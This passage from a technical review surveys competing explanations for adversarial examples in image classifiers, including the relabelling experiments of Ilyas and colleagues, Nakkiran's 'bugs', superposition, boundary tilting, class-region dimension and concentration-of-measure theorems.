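Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for small budgets, adversarial training in this setting learns the correct means but overestimates the variances, which reduces the weight on the second pixel relative to the first. Accuracy and robustness don't always conflict. The paper gives a similar example where adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier that standard training misses.

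### The relabelling experiment

These examples show that useful, non-robust features could exist. To find out whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD towards it, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A photograph of a dog still looked like a dog, but the network now called it, say, a frog.
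3. They gave the altered image the target label, so the picture of a dog became a training example for "frog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images in the standard way, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

One version used random targets, so the label was unrelated to what a person sees in the picture. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every picture that looked like a dog had the label "frog". A network that learned from the visible content of the second version would call real dogs frogs and get almost every test image wrong.

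| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Test accuracy on nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The network trained on next-class labels had seen the label "frog" only on pictures of dogs, yet it recognised many real frogs. The perturbations connected that label to real frogs, so they must contain something that photographs of frogs also contain. If the perturbations had worked only because of accidents in the first network's weights, a new network could not have learned from them to classify unaltered photographs.

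Two control tests support this reading. Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network against next-class labels to see how often it followed the visible content, and its predictions matched those labels on only 16.2% of the test images. They also repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, whose predictions small perturbations rarely change. Without informative perturbations, the new network learned to give images the next class's label, such as "frog" for a dog, and it matched 65.5% of the next-class labels but only 5.8% of the ordinary ones.

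The higher accuracy with random labels is weaker evidence. If a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, random labels make it uninformative, but an attack towards "cat" still raises it slightly, and a new network could learn from that increase. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features of the randomly labelled images, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. When trained on the next-class version, it reached 6.8%, below chance, so leaked robust features can't explain the 43.7%.

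Another objection, from Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), is that the new network might be copying the old one from its answers, a process called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the experiment also works when the new network has a different design, so the new network can't be recovering the old one's weights. They accept that it may be recovering the old network's features, since that is what they set out to show.

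The experiment shows that ordinary attacks on these networks change patterns that help to classify new photographs. It doesn't measure how much of the shift in a representation comes from these patterns. It also doesn't show that every adversarial example contains them, which Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim.

### Copied representations as training data

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered a randomly chosen image to give it the same penultimate-layer representation as a training image, using a search much like the copying attack of Sabour and colleagues. The result tended to look like the randomly chosen image, but they gave it the training image's label. A new network trained on such images reached 87.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

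When an attacker alters a picture of a car so that its representation matches a dog's, the altered pixels can therefore contain enough information to teach another network about dogs. This may also explain why the representations that Sabour and colleagues copied fitted so naturally among those of real images.

Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the search with an adversarially trained network, so that the new images would mainly contain features that network used. A network trained on these images in the standard way classified 48.2% of test images correctly under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.25, compared with 4.5% after standard training on the original images and 82.5% after adversarial training. Changing only the training images made an ordinary network considerably more robust, so the data contribute to the vulnerability, along with the architecture and the training method.

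A network can be sensitive to a pattern that isn't in the image. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one containing a handwritten digit and the other a meaningless square, and randomly placed the digit at the top or bottom. The input gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, because the digit appears in the other position in other images, whereas those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. An attacker can therefore give a standard network evidence for another class by changing a part of the image that is irrelevant to its true class.

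### Why one perturbation fools several networks

If the photographs contain useful but non-robust features, networks trained separately on similar photographs will tend to learn the same ones. A perturbation that changes such a feature should fool all the networks that use it. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that different networks share errors because they resemble the same linear classifier. Both explanations trace the similarity to the data. They are compatible because a linear classifier can also rely on non-robust features.

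Ilyas and colleagues tested their account with five network designs. They trained each design on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50, then measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs to estimate how readily it learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also trained separate copies of the designs on the original data and attacked them with perturbations computed on the ResNet-50. The perturbations more often fooled the designs that had been more accurate in the first test. Shared features would produce this result, but five designs is a small sample, and some other property could explain both the higher accuracy and the greater vulnerability.

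### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed how to make adversarial examples without such features. He trained one ResNet-18 as the target of the attack and ten more from different random starting weights. He then searched for a perturbation that minimises

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x + δ, y),

where f is the network under attack, t is the wrong label he wants from it, and f_i are the ten others, which should keep giving the correct label y. If the perturbation added a feature that most networks use, the ten others would react to it and the second term would rise.

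At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. But when Nakkiran tested the examples on a newly trained network not used in the search, only 0.8% of this attack's examples produced the same wrong label, compared with 52.1% of PGD's. He then used both kinds of example in the next-class experiment.

| Attack used to make the training images | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement with next-class labels |
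|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new networks learned nothing useful about real photographs from his examples and followed the visible content instead. Nakkiran calls these examples bugs, meaning errors of one classifier that don't reflect any property of the data. Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs exist, and add that when a perturbation doesn't fool other networks and they also learn nothing from it, this strengthens the case for a link between transfer and useful features.

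In the rows for ordinary PGD, the new network's predictions under the ℓ∞ attack matched the visible content more often than the faint patterns, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Which kind of feature a network relies on more therefore seems to depend on the attack, and perhaps on details of training. Even so, 23.7% is far more than a network could score from the visible content alone.

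Small perturbations can fool a network even when the data have no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated all-black and all-white images, with pixel values near −1 or +1, then added random pixel noise and gave 10% of the images wrong labels. A simple linear classifier can separate the two classes and withstand perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran attributes the change to the wrong labels, which the network later fitted by changing its output steeply between similar images.

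He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, it is possible to construct a fragile one that takes the same values on all real images and differs only on perturbed ones, so by this definition every collection of images has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, in which a feature combines a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless part. But they point out that an attack would flip only the useless part. A new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs. The networks in their experiment did not fail, so the result is stronger evidence than the definition alone suggests.

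### How many attacks are bugs

Nakkiran had to search specifically for bugs, so his results don't show how often an ordinary attack produces them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated this for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights and averaged the four networks' output probabilities. Their metric is

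(distance between the average outputs for the original and altered images) / (typical distance between the average outputs for ordinary images of the two classes).

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A value near 1 means the other networks' probabilities differ as much between the altered image and its original as between an ordinary frog and an ordinary dog. A value near 0 means the perturbation hardly changes their probabilities, so it is probably a bug of the attacked network. The table counts successful attacks with a value below 0.1 as bugs.

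| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| | 8/255 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

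On the standard network, bugs make up most of the successful attacks at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a bug often needs a smaller perturbation than a change of features does, and that PGD tends to change features once the budget is large enough. The cluster leaping that Su and colleagues observed was also on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so it probably involved useful features more than bugs. Bugs can still be common in the space around an image when few successful attacks use them, since Nakkiran searched for bugs at the same budget and found them for nearly every image.

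The shares for different networks are not directly comparable because they cover only the attacks that succeeded. At 8/255, bugs account for a larger share of the successful attacks on an adversarially trained network than on a standard one, but far fewer attacks on it succeed. Both kinds of attack need larger perturbations to succeed after adversarial training, so the training seems to protect against bugs as well as make the features more robust.

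Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which applies harmful weight changes during training, protects mainly against bugs. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that changes the features a network relies on. It averaged 0.013 per pixel after both standard training and SAM, but 0.051 after adversarial training. They had suspected that SAM would help with bugs because the loss rises steeply in random directions around them. Around other adversarial examples, the loss is about as smooth as around natural images. Bugs are also less stable. When the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured examples made by Nakkiran's method, about 86% returned to the correct label, compared with under 5% of those made by ordinary PGD at 16/255.

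The metric measures transfer, so it identifies useful features only indirectly. It would count a pattern that predicts the class as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it. The share also depends on the cut-off, and at 1/255 it falls from 64.3% to 23.1% when the cut-off is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of example lie on a spectrum, and they warn that the method may not suit architectures whose training runs give very different results.

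Crawford and colleagues also used the metric to study networks trained on images made to contain mainly robust features. Their network correctly classified 42.2% of images at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255 counted as bugs, so bugs don't explain most of the difference. They conclude that the network had built new non-robust features out of the images. This fits Nakkiran's complaint that the definition depends on the classifier, and it means that editing a network's training images doesn't reliably control its features.

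### Features that share directions

A network may also be vulnerable because of how it stores its features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which they call superposition. Each feature has its own direction, and the representation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. At most n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, so if there are more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. This causes little trouble when only a few features are active at once.

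Three features can share a plane if their directions, v₁, v₂ and v₃, have length 1 and lie at 120 degrees to one another. If their strengths are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the representation is h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so a unit that reads the first feature computes

⟨v₁, h⟩ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃.

If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, this unit outputs 1. The units for the other two features get −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so all three readings are correct. An attacker who can change each strength by up to 0.3 can lower x₁ to 0.7 and raise the other two to 0.3, which gives a reading of 0.7 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.4. If the three directions were perpendicular, the same attack would leave the reading at 0.7. A later unit that responds only to values above 0.5 would miss the feature because of the interference.

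An attacker can shift a reading further when more features overlap. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical (root mean square) overlap between two directions is at least 0.2. If every overlap had that size, changing each of the other 99 strengths by 0.01, with the right signs, would move a reading by about 0.2. These small effects add up across learned features as they do across pixels. A network can use negative constants to cancel the small interference from ordinary images, but these don't protect it when an attacker coordinates many features at once. The errors can also build up across layers, because each layer's false readings are inputs to the next.

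In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended an experiment by Elhage and colleagues to test whether superposition causes vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features are rarely active, storing more of them improves the reconstruction, so they could control superposition by changing how often each feature was active, from 100% to 10% of the time. They attacked each of 30 networks with perturbations 10% as long as the average input.

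The networks became more vulnerable as superposition increased, but vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, perhaps because each feature then interferes with only one other. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because fewer active features give an attack fewer routes through the network.

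Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared, the standard network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. But robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that how the features overlap matters as well as how many there are.

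In real networks, nobody knows the full list of features, so superposition can't be measured directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. On ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild with the same number of entries, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD increased the average number of active entries from 33 to 42 in the first of the network's four stages and from 126 to 351 in the last. The attack therefore disturbed many more features in the last stage, which feeds the penultimate representation, than near the input.

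Both results also fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, the network has fewer features to represent, and its activations become easier to rebuild even if interference never caused the vulnerability. An attack that adds faint evidence for another class would also activate additional features. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to change the amount of superposition in a real network without changing what it has learned. Gorton and Lewis say that no method yet exists for controlling superposition in real networks.

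The relabelling experiment is hard to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks can learn from the perturbations because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. But a new network starts from different random weights and may arrange its features differently, so the same combination might not interfere in the same way. For their suggestion to hold, separately trained networks would need to have similar patterns of overlap, or the combination would have to be informative in itself, as Ilyas and colleagues propose.

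## Third explanation: every image lies close to every class region

The third explanation concerns where a network's class regions lie among all possible images, whereas the first two concern the patterns it responds to. A classifier labels every setting of the 3,072 pixel values, including settings that look like static, so the region it labels "cat" contains far more than photographs of cats. If that region passes close to every photograph of a dog, a small perturbation can move any dog photograph into it. The copying attack of Sabour and colleagues suggests that the same is true of every class, since its guide images came from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

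### Boundaries that run alongside the data

Networks label new photographs accurately, which suggests that the classes are well separated, yet every photograph lies a tiny distance from another class's region. Tanay and Griffin (2016) address this apparent contradiction in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that photographs occupy only a thin part of pixel space. The boundary has to pass between the classes within that part, but outside it the boundary can go almost anywhere, including very close to the data.

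Suppose images have only two pixel values, with one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The vertical line through the origin separates the classes and is at a distance of 1 from each. If this boundary is rotated by 84 degrees, its normal, the direction perpendicular to it, turns from (1, 0) to (cos 84°, sin 84°), or about (0.105, 0.995). The classes' scores, which are their dot products with the normal, become 0.105 and −0.105. Their signs haven't changed, so accuracy is still perfect. But because the normal has length 1, the size of each score is also the distance to the boundary, which has fallen from 1 to about 0.105. Lowering the second pixel of (1, 0) by 0.11 is now enough to change its label.

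Multiplying the weights by a constant to restore the original scores of 1 and −1 gives weights of (1, 9.5). This classifier gives every image in the data the same score as the upright classifier, but it puts a weight of 9.5 on a pixel that is zero in all of them. The margin is the same, but the input gradient is 9.6 times as long.

With real images, tilting the boundary usually changes some labels, though often very few. Tanay and Griffin give an example in which the data are normally distributed and vary 1,000 times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the direction with less variation changes the label of only 0.2% of the images.

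A tilt can also improve accuracy, as it did for the two-pixel classifier that illustrated non-robust features. Tanay and Griffin call the resulting adversarial examples type 1 when the tilt is no larger than the best accuracy requires, and type 2 when it is larger. Type 1 resembles the useful, non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, and type 2 is closer to Nakkiran's bugs.

To see how much tilt training produces, Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. They measured the angle between each classifier's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was 4 degrees with a strong penalty on large weights and 83 degrees with a weak one. Test error was lowest for penalties in between. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, a common way to prepare data, the angle reached 85.5 degrees and the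 test error was only 1.2%. The rescaling had magnified pixels near the edge of the image that almost never change, so an attacker could change the label without altering the digit.

They also enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels per side, and the perturbations needed to fool 99% of the test digits looked just as strong as before. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found that larger images made neural networks more vulnerable. The weight penalty may explain the difference, because it favours spreading a weight evenly over neighbouring pixels that carry the same information.

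### Is tilting a kind of overfitting?

Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks tilt their boundaries because they overfit, or fit accidents of the training images. One of their artificial experiments shows how this can happen. The two classes differed only in whether the right half of the image was black or white, and 5% of the images were replaced with pure noise. A linear classifier that tolerated some training errors had a tilt angle of about 3 degrees, but the angle was 87 degrees when the classifier had to fit every image, including the noise. Similarly, in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, a network lost its robustness while fitting wrong labels.

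In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. Test error fell as the training set grew, but under standard training, attacks succeeded about as often as before. This is evidence against overfitting as the main cause, because more data should reduce overfitting. They tested handwritten characters, clothing and artificial letters with a large perturbation budget of 0.3. On photographs of faces, they also measured the average size of the perturbation and reached the same conclusion.

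These results count against overfitting as the main cause, but they don't rule out tilting. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers never tilted in directions where the data didn't vary at all, because there was nothing to fit there. But in a neural network, the random starting weights persist in those directions, and more photographs of the same kind wouldn't correct them. Adversarial training adds images that vary in those directions, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it works by removing the tilt.

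### Adversarial examples on and off the data

If the boundary is tilted, attacks should push images away from the data, in directions where the data hardly vary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise how many such directions there are. This number, the codimension, is the number of pixel dimensions minus the number of dimensions of the data. If the photographs of a class vary in about 20 ways, about 3,050 of the 3,072 pixel dimensions lead away from them.

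Stutz and colleagues tested in which direction attacks move images. They generated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of shape. Because they knew how each image had been made, they could find the unperturbed letter nearest to any adversarial example. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly perpendicular to the data manifold, the thin surface on which the real images lie. A cruder test on handwritten characters gave the same result.

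Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold itself. They changed the inputs to an image generator, such as the rotation of a letter, so every candidate was a plausible image. Adversarial examples were much harder to find this way than by changing pixels directly. The changes were visibly meaningful, like removing the tail of an 8, and usually altered the pixels more. These attacks also succeeded less often as test error fell. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary classification errors found by deliberate search.

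Adversarial examples therefore do not all lie off the data manifold, although the usual, barely visible ones mostly did in these experiments. The experiments used small, simple images, and the manifold of real photographs is much harder to model. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues also shows that some perturbations contain patterns found in real photographs. Both findings can hold if those patterns vary only slightly among photographs, because a perturbation can then move an image off the manifold by exaggerating a real pattern.

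### Measuring a whole class region

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure the class regions directly. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that it assigns to c with high confidence:

PM = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of pixel values. To draw a sample, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the log-probability of c, keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. For the CIFAR-10 networks they collected up to a million samples per class.

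Strictly speaking, every such region has all D dimensions, because a network that gives an image a probability of 95% also gives more than 90% to every image that is similar enough. It is more useful to know the number of directions in which the region extends far, which the researchers estimate in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular:

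PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ⋯)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ⋯).

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 1, 1 and 0.1 give 2.2, so a direction with little variation hardly counts.

The second estimate, called two nearest neighbours (2NN), uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of dimension d, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ. Half of the ratios therefore exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.035 for 20 and 1.0014 for 500. Fitting d to the observed ratios gives the estimate. In high dimensions the estimate is too low unless the number of samples is exponentially large, so the figures for networks are lower bounds.

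| Images sampled | Pixel values | Participation ratio | 2NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

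The standard network classified 94.8% of clean images correctly and none under attack. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had results similar to CLIP's, with a participation ratio above 130,000 at a confidence of 0.8.

CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers defined a region as all images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". Replacing the caption with a meaningless string of letters gave a region of about the same dimension. But ordinary photographs reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a short, vague caption, so a region with a threshold of 0.6 probably contains few of them.

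Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and photographs exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, and that a network can't become robust until its class regions have about as few dimensions as human concepts do.

### Eighteen networks compared

If this explanation is correct, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional class regions, and those regions should lie farther from other images. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. Both estimates of the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained these networks specifically to lower it. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

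For the second prediction, they measured how far each search moved from its starting noise. The average squared ℓ2 distance was close to zero for the regions of highest dimension and about 600 for those of lowest dimension. Two random noise images have an average squared distance of 3072/6 = 512, so in the most robust networks the search ended farther from its start than another random image would typically be. Searches for the class "truck" that started from photographs gave slightly shorter distances, but the ranking of the networks was much the same.

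Samples from standard networks looked like noise. The researchers could recognise horses, dogs and deer in samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy. These samples came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, which were 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples were all unrecognisable.

Adversarial training greatly reduced the number of directions in which the samples varied, but even in the most robust networks, the main directions matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

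### Dimension and distance in a simple model

To show why dimension should affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, centred at a random point. For a random image x, they derive

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R_eff)².

The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the squared difference between x and the centre averages 1/6. The second term covers the d directions in which the ellipsoid does extend. Across these directions, x typically lies √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. R_eff is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, which the researchers draw uniformly from 6 to 30. The average squared radius is (30³ − 6³)/(3 × 24) = 372, so R_eff is about 19.3.

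With d = 20, the first term is 3052/6, or about 509. The second is zero, because √(20/6) is about 1.8, which is less than 19.3. With d = 3,060, the first term falls to 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, for a total of about 13.

The paper, however, gives a squared distance of about 50 near full dimension. An exact calculation of the nearest point on such an ellipsoid gives about 52, so the paper's figure is right and the formula's is too low. The error comes from treating the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R_eff. This ignores the ellipsoid's short axes, which are the main directions in which a random point lies outside it.

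Raising the dimension from 20 to nearly 3,072 cuts the Euclidean distance from about 22.6 to 7.2, which is still far more than the 1.74 that the usual budget allows. In this model, a higher dimension can therefore bring a class region closer, but not close enough to explain imperceptible attacks.

### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

The evidence from the 18 networks is correlational, and the two measurements are not independent. Each search starts from random noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of 1/(1/3072 + 1/1,000,000), or about 3,063, almost exactly the standard network's ratio. If a small change is enough to make that network confident, the samples are still nearly pure noise, so their participation ratio must be high. A network that requires large, coordinated changes will produce samples with more in common and a lower ratio. So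 dimension and distance both partly measure how far gradient ascent has to go, which an attack on the network also measures.

The distances are also upper bounds, because the search may miss closer members of the region. Gradient ascent also tends to find the parts of a region that it can reach easily. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with gradient masking, where sampling would have been much slower, and their search failed for two combinations of network and class.

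The 0.9 confidence threshold makes the comparison between standard and robust networks less fair. Standard networks often give the correct class of a CIFAR-10 photograph a probability of at least 95%, but robust networks usually give it only 60–70%. The threshold therefore includes most photographs for a standard network and excludes most for a robust one. Dividing all of a standard network's scores by the same number greater than 1 would shrink its high-confidence regions without changing its labels or its robustness. Some of the trend across the 18 networks could come from this difference in confidence, and comparing networks at matched confidence would show how much.

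An earlier study avoids the noise problem but finds a different trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat slices of pixel space for images that the network assigned to a target class with 50% probability. Each slice passed through a training image from another class. Two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, a random line will usually hit a plane but miss another line. The smallest slice that reliably contains such an image therefore indicates the dimension of the class region. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough, so the regions had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions.

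This supports the claim that class regions are high-dimensional, but it doesn't show that they are close, because the search had no distance limit. But Fort and colleagues found higher dimensions in networks that were more accurate and in those more robust to random noise and other image corruptions. Averaging several networks, though, improved accuracy and lowered the dimension. They didn't measure robustness to attacks, so their results don't directly contradict the 2026 study, which Fort and Ganguli also worked on. The results do show that a higher dimension can accompany better performance.

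A high-dimensional class region doesn't always make a classifier fragile. The classifier that separates bright images from dark ones assigns more than 90% probability to "bright" whenever the average pixel value exceeds about 0.54, assuming its weighted sum is the difference between two class scores. That region extends in nearly every direction, and random noise, with an average of 0.5, lies very close to it. This classifier would therefore look fragile by both of the measures used on the 18 networks. Yet the worst perturbation within the usual budget reduces its margin by only 16%. Robustness therefore can't generally require low-dimensional class regions, though low dimension may still matter for classes such as "cat".

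The comparison with people is also less direct than it seems, because the 10 to 20 dimensions describe collections of photographs, while the networks' figures describe everything the networks accept. People recognise a cat in a drawing or a photograph with visible noise, so the set of images a person would confidently call a cat is larger than any collection of cat photographs.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people more directly. The study used an image generator and a gradient-free evolutionary search to make 1,008 images, each of which led two of four robust ImageNet networks to disagree confidently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with them 49% to 51% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because every answer matched exactly one of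 the two networks, but no network did noticeably better than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These agreed with people 67% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among people. Robust networks therefore still draw some class boundaries in different places from people, even among images that people can classify consistently.

Salvatore and colleagues also compare their account with the alternatives. They consider purely linear explanations incomplete because multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones. Some theorems derive vulnerability from the number of pixels, which training can't change, whereas training can change the dimension of a class region. They cite the on-manifold examples of Stutz and colleagues as evidence against theories in which networks fail only away from the data. Their own account allows failures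 both on and off the data manifold, because a class region that fills most of pixel space comes close to both photographs and noise.

Against the non-robust features explanation, they argue that robust networks compress the whole class region rather than just ignoring certain patterns. This doesn't distinguish the two explanations. If a faint pattern is enough for a network to classify an image as a cat with high confidence, then almost any noise image with that pattern added belongs to the "cat" region, so the region extends in nearly every direction. A network that stops using the pattern will have a smaller region. High dimension could therefore be a consequence of relying on faint patterns rather than a separate cause of vulnerability. One could test this by training a network to have lower-dimensional class regions without showing it any attacked images, then measuring its robust accuracy.

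## Is the sensitivity forced by high dimension or produced by training?

The explanations differ most on whether a robust network is possible. One view is that images have so many pixels that every classifier must have a decision boundary close to almost every image, so no training method can remove the sensitivity. Another is that robust networks exist but training produces fragile ones, which a better method could avoid. Theorems support both views, but under different assumptions about the data.

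### Why most points lie near a boundary

The squared coordinates of a random point on the surface of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, which is 0.018 for n = 3,072. If we call one coordinate the height, almost the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator, where the height is 0. For n = 3,072, only about 0.3% of the surface has a height above 0.05.

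Now suppose a classifier labels every point above the equator "dog" and every point below it "cat". A move of just over 0.05 is enough to turn more than 99% of the dogs into cats. No other boundary that splits the surface in half can prevent this, because no region of the same area grows less than a hemisphere when we add every point within a given distance of it. This fact is an isoperimetric inequality, and the crowding of points near any such boundary is called concentration of measure.

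*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the version of this argument for normally distributed data. Among regions with the same probability, those on one side of a flat boundary gain the least probability when expanded by a fixed distance. So if a classifier errs on 1% of points that vary with standard deviation 1 in every direction, at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error. That distance is the same in any number of dimensions, but the typical length of a point grows as √d. In 3,072 dimensions the typical length is about 55, so 2.33 is only about 4% of it.

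### Theorems that hold for any classifier

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this geometry to an artificial task. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to say which sphere a point is on. If it errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

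Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million such points and tested it on 20 million new ones without an error. A search along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum.

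But the theorem only covers classifiers that make errors. A perfect classifier for this task can simply check whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. Common methods do badly. Giving a point the label of its nearest neighbour fails, for example, because a point on the outer sphere is typically 1.84 from a random point on the same sphere but only 1.64 from one on the inner sphere.

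A theorem by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, also covers classifiers that make no errors. Take images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. Then a random image of that class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another class's region, with probability at least

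1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

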